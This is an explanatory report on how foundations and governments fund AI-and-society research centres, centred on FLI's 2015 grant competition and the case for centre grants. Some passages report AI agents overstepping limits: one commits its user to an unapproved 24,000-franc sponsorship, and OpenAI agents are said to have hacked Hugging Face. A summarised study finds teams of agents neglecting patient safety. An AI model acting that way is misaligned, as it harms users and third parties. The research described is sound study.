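# Funding transdisciplinary research centres for AI and society: what foundations and governments have paid for, and how the grants were structured

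## What is a transdisciplinary research centre for AI and society, and how does money reach one?

A research centre for AI and society is an organisation, usually inside a university, whose staff study the risks of artificial intelligence and its effects on people. The staff usually include computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and economists. Unlike a few academics who share a project, a centre has its own director, budget and programme. Foundations, governments and private donors have paid for such centres since 2005. Many of the centres describe their work as transdisciplinary. The word has a fairly exact meaning, but many people use it loosely, and whether a centre fits the exact meaning affects what kind of funding suits it.

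### What the word means

The definitions that policymakers are most likely to meet come from *Addressing societal challenges using transdisciplinary research* (2020), by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. In multidisciplinary research, people from several disciplines work on one theme and share findings, but they keep their own methods and don't try to merge their results. In interdisciplinary research, people from unrelated disciplines cross into each other's subjects and build new knowledge together. Transdisciplinary research is interdisciplinary research that also includes participants from outside the universities, such as officials, firms, charities or members of the public. These participants and the researchers jointly define the research questions in a first phase that the OECD calls "co-design".

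Who is liable when an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks for its user, causes damage? The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, listed liability for autonomous systems as a topic in its 2015 call for research proposals, *Grants RFP Overview*. The question is still open. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) retells a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

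A multidisciplinary team would write several separate papers about this. The lawyer might start with agency law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that, under this law, an agent's acts bind the principal (here the user) if they fall within the authority the agent had or appeared to have. She might then turn to product liability and find little that applies. The EU's new directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, it compensates people only for death or injury, damage to property, and the loss of data they do not use professionally, so it would not cover an unwanted sponsorship bill. The economist would ask which party could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost. The computer scientist would search the agent's logs for the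 step that went wrong. Even if all the papers were good, they would not show a judge how to get from the log to a verdict.

Yao's own paper takes an interdisciplinary approach to the question, though it has a single author and a centre would assign several people. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that plans are commitments, which rule out some later choices and guide others. It also uses existing tort rules on contractors, on professionals whose advice people rely on, and on employees who leave their assigned work to do something else. With these ideas, a court can look in the log for the point where the agent left the undertaking its user had authorised. In the Davos case the user set the goal and the agent chose the means, so a lot depends on whether the agent ever asked him to approve the sponsorship. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which developers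 would have to build agents that check their constraints and keep logs a court can use. Someone working only in law or only in engineering would have had less reason to propose this.

The work becomes transdisciplinary when people with a stake in the answer help to set the question. An insurer might care less about fault than about how often such losses happen. A user in Heyneman's position might mostly want a way to cancel the deal the next morning. A legislator might ask whether new liability rules are needed. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament split over whether to bring back AI liability rules that the European Commission proposed in 2022 and later withdrew (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability act that would cover the development and testing of AI, before it is sold. Arba Kokalari,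 from the centre-right, thought the existing AI Act was enough. If both had helped to set a team's question, it would probably not spend its first year on the Davos case.

### How centres use it

Utrecht University, in *What is transdisciplinary research?*, warns that definitions of the term are contested and mentions a rival to the OECD's, in which the aim is a synthesis above the level of any single discipline. The US National Academies lean towards that view in *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025). Their glossary defines transdisciplinary work as "advancement and integration of discipline-specific theories, concepts, and methods" and does not mention anyone outside academia. An appendix adds that such work "often involves" partners from other parts of society, so the National Academies treat outside partners as common but optional. Usage among funders is unsettled enough that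 the Research on Research Institute (RoRI, 2024) examined seven calls for proposals to find out what the funders meant by the word.

The strict sense is more useful because the loose sense is hard to distinguish from "interdisciplinary". In the strict sense, many centres that call themselves transdisciplinary are interdisciplinary. One example is the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich. *About IEAI* describes the institute's research as "inter-, multi-, and transdisciplinary", but the outside contact it describes is mostly workshops, conferences and other events where industry and civil society meet academics. These events are worthwhile, but attending one does not give a firm a say in what the institute studies, though individual projects may well go further.

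The University of Ottawa promises that research at its AI + Society Initiative will include the voices of Indigenous people, seniors, people with disabilities and others whom AI may harm. Including their voices can mean interviewing them or giving them a vote on the research agenda. Other centres don't make this promise. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, for example, describes its research only as interdisciplinary.

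So the word "transdisciplinary" on a centre's website is weak evidence. Better evidence is whether people outside the university helped choose the research questions, and did so early enough to change them. The timing depends a good deal on how the centre receives its money.

### The forms the money takes

A project grant pays a small team for one defined piece of research. In its 2015 call, FLI offered grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years, and it preferred applicants who could state what they would produce each year. A team therefore has to settle its question before there is any money to pay for discussing it with outsiders.

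A centre grant sets up or sustains an organisation, which then chooses and directs its own projects. FLI's centre grants were larger than its project grants, at about $500,000 to $1.5 million, and a centre could pass part of the money to other institutions as subawards, which FLI discouraged for project grants. A centre picks many of its questions after the grant begins, so it has time to pick them with other people, though nothing requires it to. The funder may also have limited the topics in advance, as FLI did when it asked for centre proposals only on AI policy and forecasting.

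Core funding is money for a centre's general running, for instance to pay an administrator, or a researcher's salary in the months between two projects. American grantmakers tend to call it general support. A centre grant with few restrictions is effectively core funding. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, for example, has core funding of £10 million over ten years (Price, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*). Even unrestricted money usually comes with an understanding about its use. When Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, recommended $100,000 of general support for FLI, it noted that the money would go mainly towards running a request for proposals.

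An endowment is capital that a centre or its university invests so that the yearly return covers the centre's costs indefinitely. It requires much more money than a fixed-term grant that provides the same yearly income. A ten-year grant of £10 million gives a centre £1 million a year. At a payout of 4%, the centre would need an endowment of £25 million to receive that amount indefinitely, and more if the payout is to keep pace with salaries.

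In regranting, a donor gives money to an organisation that selects the final recipients. Elon Musk did this when he gave FLI $10 million, of which $6 million was for the 2015 call, according to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy then did the same with a grant of $1,186,000, which, according to *Future of Life Institute general support*, let FLI fund more of the good proposals it had received. A donor that regrants avoids hiring expert staff but gives up some control, and it can negotiate how much. Open Philanthropy had raised the possibility of its grant near the end of the first round of review, when it could still comment on which proposals should go forward. One of its advisers argued for 11 of them. Ten went forward, most or all of which Open Philanthropy thought would otherwise have dropped out, and four of the ten eventually won grants.

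In a donor-advised fund, a donor gives money to a public charity, which becomes the owner, keeps the gift in a separate account and makes grants from it on the donor's advice. FLI ran the competition and advised on whom to pay, and its donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation made the grants. Researchers continued to deal with FLI, while their universities' grants offices dealt mostly with the fund. This let FLI, founded only the year before, run an international competition without first setting up its own payments department.

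### The host and its overheads

Most centres are not legal persons and cannot sign a contract, so the host institution, normally a university, employs the staff and receives the grant on the centre's behalf. The centre also has to belong to a part of its host. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is in the Faculty of Philosophy, according to the university's *About the Institute*, although its research also covers law, social science and computer science. Several universities may share a centre in a hub-and-spoke structure, in which one institution leads and holds the grant while partners run parts of the programme. The Leverhulme centre has its hub in Cambridge and partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley.

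A university that hosts a centre has costs that don't belong to any one project. A philosopher there uses a heated office, a library and a payroll department whichever question she is working on. Universities recover these indirect costs, or overhead, by adding a percentage to each grant. FLI allowed at most 15% on its project grants, so a team with $300,000 of research costs could add up to $45,000 if the cap applied to those costs. A university whose real overhead is higher has to cover the rest from other funds. FLI evidently expected some institutions to object, because it invited applicants from those that did to get in touch about other organisations that could administer the grant.

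### One grant from call to closure

FLI released the request for proposals for its 2015 competition on 22 January, according to the *Grants Timeline* (2015). Applicants had until 1 March to send an initial proposal of 300 to 500 words for a project, or 500 to 1,000 for a centre, with a draft budget and the lead researcher's CV. Applicants for a centre also had to name their co-investigators. Five weeks is very little time to find partners outside the university and agree on a question with them, so an applicant planning transdisciplinary work would have needed those partners already.

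A panel screened the initial proposals and invited some applicants to the second stage around 21 March. FLI told applicants in its *Grants FAQ* that it would generally not give significant feedback on initial project proposals but was likely to do so for centres. Full proposals were due on 17 May and ran to 15 pages, or 20 for centres, with a detailed budget and a list of all the senior staff's other current and pending funding. Two-stage review saves most applicants from writing a full proposal and most reviewers from reading one. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, then a panel of scientists ranked them and could trim the budgets.

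FLI scheduled the announcement of its recommendations for 1 July and used the following weeks for due diligence, the checks a funder makes on a recipient before paying it. It planned to pay the grants on 1 September, a little over seven months after the call, and the grant period began the same day.

A new centre has to hire staff before its research can start, whereas a project whose staff are already in post can begin at once. The host has to advertise the posts and wait while the people it appoints work out their notice elsewhere. The grant period runs during this time unless the funder agrees to a later start. The University of Cambridge (2015) announced the Leverhulme centre in early December 2015, and the centre launched ten months later, in October 2016. A delay of that length matters little in a ten-year grant, but it would use up more than a quarter of a three-year grant.

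During the grant, the recipient reports on its work. FLI and its donor-advised fund monitored performance through grant reports, which they could compare with the yearly outputs applicants had listed. Transdisciplinary work is harder to monitor this way because partners who help direct the research will change the plan. The OECD advises funders to allow for changing goals, to judge benefits to society as well as publications, and to expect higher management costs than for ordinary research.

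When a grant ends, a project team can disband, but a centre still has salaries to pay. Unless the funder renews the grant, another funder steps in or the host takes over the posts, the centre shrinks to what its remaining grants can support, or closes. FLI's one-year grants were due to end on 31 August 2016 and its multi-year grants on 31 August 2018. It promised no renewals and said only that later competitions would probably focus on the areas that had gone best.

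### Main centres and programmes by date

- 2005: Future of Humanity Institute, University of Oxford. Funder: James Martin, through the university's James Martin 21st Century School.
- 2015: Future of Life Institute grants competition. Funders: Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy.
- 2015: Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, University of Cambridge. Funder: Leverhulme Trust.
- 2019: Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, Technical University of Munich. Funder: Meta (then Facebook), later with others.
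- 2019: Institute for Ethics in AI, University of Oxford. Funder: Stephen A. Schwarzman.
- 2023: Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS), led by the University of Maryland. Funders: the US National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

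## Why should foundations or governments pay for such centres at all?

There are five main arguments for funding a centre. Firms underfund research on AI's risks, the questions cross disciplines, peer review treats interdisciplinary proposals badly, governments need advice from people outside the AI firms, and a new field needs somewhere to train people. Most of these are arguments for more research money or better ways of distributing it, and project grants could meet those needs. The arguments about advice and training also favour a lasting organisation over a series of projects, but only the training argument gives much reason to put that organisation in a university.

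### Research on AI's risks as a public good

A public good is something that many people can use at once and that its maker cannot easily keep from those who haven't paid. Published research on how AI systems fail comes close to being one. If a firm pays to find out why its agents ignore safety problems and publishes the answer, rivals, regulators and hospitals can all use it for free. Because the firm bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, it will tend to fund less of this research than would be worthwhile for society, so someone who isn't seeking a profit should pay for the rest. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, reasons this way about medical data. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) justifies more than $125 million of the foundation's grants on the ground that no single institution has enough incentive or capacity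 to pay for some valuable datasets.

However, AI firms now pay for a good deal of safety research themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The dollar value can only be guessed at roughly. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but this includes the machines that serve customers. If between a quarter and half of it went to research and development, the safety share would be worth about $150 million to $300 million for the three months, not counting salaries. Anthropic also cautions that the 6% does not measure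 its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives best guesses about donors, based on public information. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) publishes planned budgets for its AI Security Institute (AISI).

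| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| AISI (financial years from April) | £66 million | £60 million |

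The bulletin's figures, including those for smaller donors, total about $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026, though some money is counted twice because donors fund one another. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out where money does the most good, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. If the higher of the two guesses above is right, Anthropic's safety computing alone now costs slightly more per year than the largest donor expects to give.

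A defender of the argument can reply that the total matters less than what it is spent on. A firm has a reason to pay for research on making its models do what customers ask, because it gains when they do, but it gains much less from a study of whether it should compensate people its agents harm. Competition also limits what a firm will do alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share filing as a statement that it will not slow its development of AI unless the whole industry does. Coefficient Giving still considers total funding too low in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, but it is not neutral, since it is trying to recruit other donors there.

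The public-good argument is therefore weaker for technical safety research than it was in 2015, but about as strong as ever for legal, economic and political questions. It is not a reason to prefer centres, because project grants can fund public goods too. AISI's Alignment Project, for example, gives grants for research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the programme has £27 million from governments, charities and firms, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

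### Questions that cross disciplines

Some questions about AI, such as liability in the Davos case, require methods from more than one discipline. People from different disciplines need time to learn how the others work, often more time than a single project allows. A centre employs them together for years, so they can answer questions that separate departments would struggle with.

A recent study shows that a second discipline can contribute a great deal, though a centre may have little to do with it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why teams of AI agents can behave less safely than one agent running on the same model. They asked a lone agent and a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers) each to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program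 had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for the lone agent. The gap was about 35 points with the next two models and roughly 5 points or less with the remaining two.

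The explanation came from social psychology. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané published experiments on diffusion of responsibility, in which each witness to an emergency is less likely to help because others could. Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. These behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap between teams and lone agents, which fell from 24 points to 4 after adjusting for them. They explained much less of the gap in a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. The study covered only Claude models. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably make the teams safer. The most reliable remedy was putting one agent in charge of safety, with power to change any file, and giving the whole team a written safety specification.

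This study did not require a centre. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, one at Harvard and one at the Constellation Institute, and the Anthropic Fellows Program paid for the work. The psychology they needed was in a famous article that anyone can look up. The study also counts against the public-good argument, because a firm's programme paid for research into the faults of the firm's own models even though rivals can use the results and code for free.

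But borrowing works best when the borrower already knows the idea exists. Most psychology students learn about diffusion of responsibility in their first year, whereas a doctrine in tort law may never reach an engineer. A borrower can also miss differences between the original setting and the new one. An agent that ignores a fault outside its own part of the program may be following instructions, as Srinivasan and colleagues point out, while a bystander in the street hasn't been told to stay out of it. A social psychologist on the team might have wanted an experiment to test whether the agent's inaction came from its instructions or from diffusion of responsibility.

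But a project grant could have paid for the psychologist. One of the Alignment Project's first 60 grants went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are working with colleagues to apply the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI. They already had a question and knew which tools they wanted to use. A centre is more useful when people need to work together for a while before they can define their question.

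### How peer review treats mixed proposals

One argument for centre grants is that they pay for good research that ordinary review would reject. Funders often send a proposal to reviewers who each know one discipline. If a proposal combines disciplines, a reviewer who can judge only half of it may mark it down, and it then loses to a narrower proposal of equal merit. A centre goes through the funder's review once, when it applies, and its director can then fund work across disciplines without returning to the reviewers for each project.

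The best-known evidence is *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016), which analysed all 18,476 proposals, successful and unsuccessful, submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. The programme covers basic research in every discipline. Applicants choose from 1,238 codes for fields of research and give each one they choose a percentage. Bromham and colleagues combined these percentages with a tree of how closely the fields are related, using a formula biologists devised to measure species diversity. A proposal in a single field scores 0. The score approaches 1 as a proposal divides its work more evenly between more distant fields, so a project by biologists and artists scores higher than one by biochemists and geneticists.

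Higher scores went with lower success. If *d* is a proposal's score, the fitted chance of funding is

1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403*d*))

This gives a 20.5% chance of funding for a proposal that scores 0, 17.4% for one that scores 0.5 and 14.7% for one that scores 1. The chance therefore falls by about six percentage points, or more than a quarter, between the lowest score and the highest. The pattern appeared in nearly all fields, and it held after Bromham and colleagues allowed for the year, the main field, the number of lead researchers and the type of university.

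This does not prove that reviewers were unfair, because the data contain no separate measure of proposal quality. Bromham and colleagues accept that mixed proposals may differ in average quality from narrower ones; they may be less focused, for instance. Bromham said the next step would be to investigate why the gap exists, according to Asian Scientist's *Interdisciplinary Research Encouraged, But Draws Less Funding*. The study also covers only one country's scheme for basic research, over a decade ago, and the score reflects the disciplines in a proposal, not whether anyone outside the university was involved. If the mixed proposals were weaker, a centre that exempted them from review would be funding weaker research.

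If the reviewers were unfair, the Australian results are a better argument for reforming review than for founding centres, because changing the reviewing is much cheaper. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, argues that specialists in one discipline may be ill-equipped to judge how a proposal would combine several, and that different kinds of mixed research may need different review processes. AISI received more than 800 applications for its 60 grants, shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants to sharpen their plans before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed them. Centres do spare researchers from writing a new proposal for every idea, which even a good panel would require. But a centre's director also has a home discipline and prejudices, and the application for the centre is itself a mixed proposal that has to get past a panel.

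### Advice from people the firms do not employ

A government that regulates AI has to understand systems it did not build. Many of the people who understand them best work for the firms it would regulate, which have their own views on what the rules should be. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that their spending on lobbyists jumped in the third quarter of 2026. If officials hear mainly from the firms, they can't easily tell a technical fact from a commercial preference, so the public should pay for experts who have no stake in the answer. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, conceding in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot currently see what happens inside AI companies. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company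 as wanting to minimise the gap between what it knows and what the public knows.

Such experts need not work in a university centre, and many of the most prominent don't. AISI, a research organisation inside a government department, tests leading AI systems before release and briefs policymakers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes how four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, a technical research lab, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.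 That averages more than $35 million a year, compared with £1 million a year for the Leverhulme centre in Cambridge.

Each of these arrangements has a weakness that a university might avoid. Ministers control AISI's budget, and they may also want AI firms to invest in the country. Embedded assessors need the company's permission to be in the building. A professor with a permanent post can criticise both the minister and the company without losing her job, at least if neither funds her centre.

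But she probably can't inspect an unreleased model. Anthropic plans to give its own embedded evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, which hardly any academic has. An evaluator needs access more than tenure to judge whether a particular model is dangerous, but access matters much less for deciding who should pay when an agent signs a contract its user never saw. So a government has a reason to want university experts for some questions and assessors or civil servants for others. In both cases it needs people who will still be in their jobs when a bill reaches committee, and by then a project team may have disbanded.

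### Training people and building a field

Funders cannot buy research if too few people are able to do it. Young researchers have good reason to avoid even an important subject if it offers no posts or supervisors. A centre at a well-known university offers both, and the university's name may persuade hiring committees elsewhere that the subject is serious. Over time, a centre should increase the number of people who can do the research, including people it never employs.

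Some evidence suggests that people are now scarcer than money. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving expects to move about $1 billion from its main funding partner, Good Ventures, to AI work in 2026, but it has not received good applications to fill many critical gaps, according to its post *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*. Its staff have started planning the missing work themselves and looking for people to do it. The post is an appeal for more grantmaking staff, so it is only indirect evidence of a shortage of researchers.

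In 2005 or 2015 a famous university's name could make an odd-sounding subject respectable. By 2026, with AI firms and donors spending at the rates above, technical safety research hardly needs that help. Funders can also bring people in more quickly without founding a centre. The Anthropic Fellows Program paid for a study this way. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving makes grants to people who want to change careers through graduate school, an internship or independent study, and decides within six weeks.

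These routes work less well for a lawyer or a philosopher than for a programmer. A grant for graduate school is useful only if a university has a supervisor for the subject, and after her doctorate the lawyer needs a post in a field where AI may still seem marginal. Project grants rarely create such posts because the funding ends with the project. This argument therefore supports centres more directly than the other arguments do, but mainly in disciplines that AI firms don't already recruit from, and only if the centre lasts long enough for its students to finish.

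### Objections to all five arguments

Even a centre that does excellent research may have little counterfactual impact, because much of the same work would have happened without the grant. Suppose a new centre hires ten researchers, six of whom would have studied the same questions in their old departments. The funder pays for ten researchers but adds only the work of four, plus any improvement in what the other six do because they work together. This risk grows when funding increases faster than the supply of researchers. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, thinks the field may be heading for a "funding shock" and asks how much new money the field could use well. Some of that money could go to new centres that hire mainly from existing ones.

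Funders can try to guard against this. FLI said it aimed to fund what others would not, and Open Philanthropy considered which of the 2015 proposals would go unfunded without its money. That check is easier for a project than for a centre, because the funder of a centre doesn't know in advance which research its money will support.

A few donors may also set the agenda for a whole field. Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion is about 56% of the bulletin's total for 2026, and most of its money comes from two people, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the large donors have been giving for years, and AI's new prominence has so far brought in little money from new donors. If the main donor has no interest in, say, how AI affects wages in poor countries, few people may study it. Coefficient Giving acknowledges some of the problem. It wants other donors partly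 so that they can support areas and organisations that Good Ventures is not well placed to fund. Core funding could reduce a donor's influence over a centre, though the director may still choose projects with the grant's renewal in mind.

The objection that a ten-year plan may be out of date within two years has become harder to dismiss. IT之家 reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in February 2026 and about 26% by August. A centre that opened in January to study how human engineers make safety decisions would have had to rethink its programme by the autumn. Coefficient Giving closed one of its calls for proposals when it came to expect advanced AI sooner and needed the staff for more urgent work.

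A centre with core funding can change its projects more easily than its staff. If it gives a permanent post to an expert on today's chatbots, it will still employ her after those chatbots have been replaced. A funder can limit its losses by releasing the money in stages. UKRI, the UK's main public funder of research, announced up to £60 million for two new AI labs but gave each only about £8 million at first, with more to follow after an assessment in autumn 2026. Staging makes hiring harder, though, because a good researcher may not leave a secure job for one that depends on next year's assessment.

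## What did the Future of Life Institute fund, and what came of it?

In January 2015 many AI researchers, including research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, signed an open letter from FLI that called for work on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk said he agreed and promised $10 million for such work, according to FLI's announcement of the first winners, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. FLI put out its request for proposals the same month, and Open Philanthropy described it as the first formal one in AI safety.

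### The plan

FLI's web copy of the request is dated 6 December 2015, long after FLI had chosen the winners. FLI planned to award about $6 million in this first round and keep the rest for later. Very roughly, it expected half the money to go to computer science, 20% to policy, 15% to law, ethics and economics, and 15% to education, but it was willing to adjust the split to suit the applications.

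FLI had already sketched what a centre on AI policy and forecasting should study. The centre would map the possible policies, from worldwide regulation to guidelines inside one organisation, and choose criteria for judging them, such as whether anyone could check that a developer was complying. It would then work out which policies best met those criteria by forecasting how AI would develop under each one, which FLI expected to be most of the work. The programme is sensible, but a centre that followed it closely would have had few questions left to settle with officials or firms, so it would have been interdisciplinary rather than transdisciplinary.

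The budget didn't leave much room for centres either. FLI planned to spend 20 per cent of the $6 million, or $1.2 million, on policy, but it was prepared to give a single centre up to $1.5 million. Under that split, it could have funded two centres of the smallest size, with $200,000 left for all other policy work.

Reviewers rated each proposal by its expected positive impact per dollar, so a team asking for $400,000 needed twice the expected impact of a team asking for $200,000. FLI told applicants that it cared about the likelihood of success multiplied by the importance of succeeding. A project with a one-in-ten chance could therefore beat a near-certain one if its result would matter more than ten times as much. Reviewers also had to consider the team's qualifications, the effect on careers and whether the work might open up new lines of research, but FLI gave no formula for combining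 these factors. The criterion is hard to apply to a project, and harder to apply to a centre that hasn't chosen its research yet.

FLI aimed to fund what others would not, so it warned applicants that the projects it wanted would generally be poor candidates for grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) or DARPA, the US military's research agency.

### The awards

Of nearly 300 applicants, 37 won grants. FLI recommended $1.5 million for one centre and about $449,000 for four conference and education grants. The other 32 grants were for research projects. Among the winners, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to make AI systems explain their decisions to people. Peter Asaro planned a book on liability when autonomous systems break the law or cause harm, a problem that came up again in the Davos case more than ten years later.

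The centre received about 21% of the money, slightly more than FLI had expected to spend on all of policy. Conferences and education received about 6%, compared with the 15% FLI had expected. The research projects averaged roughly $158,000, in the lower part of the advertised range.

One reason is that FLI changed its advice halfway through. After hearing from the first-round reviewers, it told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were thinking of withdrawing, because a 15-page proposal was a lot of work for so little money. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy thought the withdrawals might partly explain why deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI models, was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

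FLI also had to spend Musk's money evenly, at $2 million in each of three years, while applicants could ask for one, two or three years of funding. Each one-year project used up some of the first year's $2 million and none of the money for later years, so FLI could not fund many short projects without leaving part of the gift unspent. Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 helped, partly because it was easier to spend. Open Philanthropy's staff also persuaded many applicants with short projects to spread their budgets over a longer period.

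FLI has published three different totals for the competition. "About $7 million" is $6 million from Musk plus Open Philanthropy's grant. The "$11M" in the announcement's title covers the whole programme, including $4 million of Musk's gift that FLI was keeping for later. FLI's archive page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists awards of $6.5 million to 37 researchers. The most likely explanation for this lower figure is that some awards shrank or fell through after July 2015. FLI's overview of its *Grantmaking work* lists only 34 grants for that year, and three average research projects would have cost about $475,000, which is close to the difference between $7 million and $6.5 million. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the archive page still lists 37 recipients.

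### The Oxford-Cambridge centre

The centre grant went to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford, for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre that would develop AI policies for governments and industry leaders. In FLI's record of the award, *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the applicants argued that policy for earlier technologies, such as nuclear fission, often came after the technology was in use. Safety strategies for AI that exceeds human abilities might take decades to put in place, they wrote, so work had to start before such AI existed. They promised to "formulate, analyze, and test" policies in advance. Their 190-word summary for lay readers, *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, does not explain how anyone would test a policy for AI that did not yet exist. It says that governments and firms would enact the policies, but does not mention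 them helping to choose the research questions.

The proposal was for a new centre, but the money went to two existing institutes, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which works on threats to human survival. The Cambridge centre announced that the two would together receive £1 million (about $1.5 million at the time) for policy and technical research. Funding existing institutes avoided the delay of setting up a new one, but outsiders can't easily tell what the grant paid for. If a researcher at the Oxford institute wrote a paper on AI policy in 2016, for example, either FLI or another donor might have funded it.

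Over three years, the longest period FLI would fund, the money came to about £330,000 a year for the two universities combined, a third of the Leverhulme centre's yearly core funding.

FLI's record of the award gives the sum, Bostrom's name and the abstract, but doesn't list anyone the centre hired or anything it published. A possible successor is the Governance of AI Programme, for which Allan Dafoe received $276,000 in FLI's next round. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists Dafoe at Yale and doesn't mention the 2015 centre, so the shared subject is the only sign of a link. Because the record covers what the centre promised but little of what it achieved, FLI's biggest grant of 2015 is nearly useless as evidence on whether centres are a good way to spend money.

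### Open Philanthropy's review

The fullest assessment of the competition is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), written a year and a half after the projects began. Open Philanthropy had paid for about a sixth of the awards, and FLI's staff reviewed the text before publication. Many of the judgements are those of Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition and then joined Open Philanthropy. Because these ties gave Open Philanthropy reasons to be kind, its criticisms are probably more reliable than its praise.

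Open Philanthropy influenced the selection partly through its adviser Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. He joined the review panel and argued for the 11 first-round proposals. Howie Lempel, who handled the grant, helped design budgets for about ten projects to fit the three-year rule. Lempel later thought the involvement had been worth the money but was less confident that it had been worth his time.

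The relationship had been tense at times, because FLI was both Open Philanthropy's partner in picking good research and was asking it for money. FLI polled its reviewers and passed on an estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality. Open Philanthropy then read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied. Any donor that gives through another grantmaker faces this problem, because the organisation that knows the applicants best also gains from making them sound good. Open Philanthropy could check the estimate only because it had someone qualified to read the proposals.

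FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or taken part in. The workshop count is weak evidence of results, since taking part may only mean giving a talk. Papers are better evidence, but some of the same people would have written papers on similar subjects without the grants. Conn reports that FLI's co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna was still citing "over 40 papers" in July 2018, so the final total is unclear. Open Philanthropy thought its own money had added relatively little to these numbers, because the competition would have gone ahead anyway.

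Dewey thought four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition. Two grants, to the Center for Applied Rationality and a summer programme it ran, also looked valuable, and Open Philanthropy later supported both directly.

Open Philanthropy had more doubts about the rest. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. Another six had gone to projects on policy and strategy. Open Philanthropy thought it somewhat likely that at least some of these six would have happened anyway, and unlikely that it would have funded them itself. The competition was meant to fund work that others would not, but up to 14 of the 37 grants may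 have paid for work that would have happened without FLI's money.

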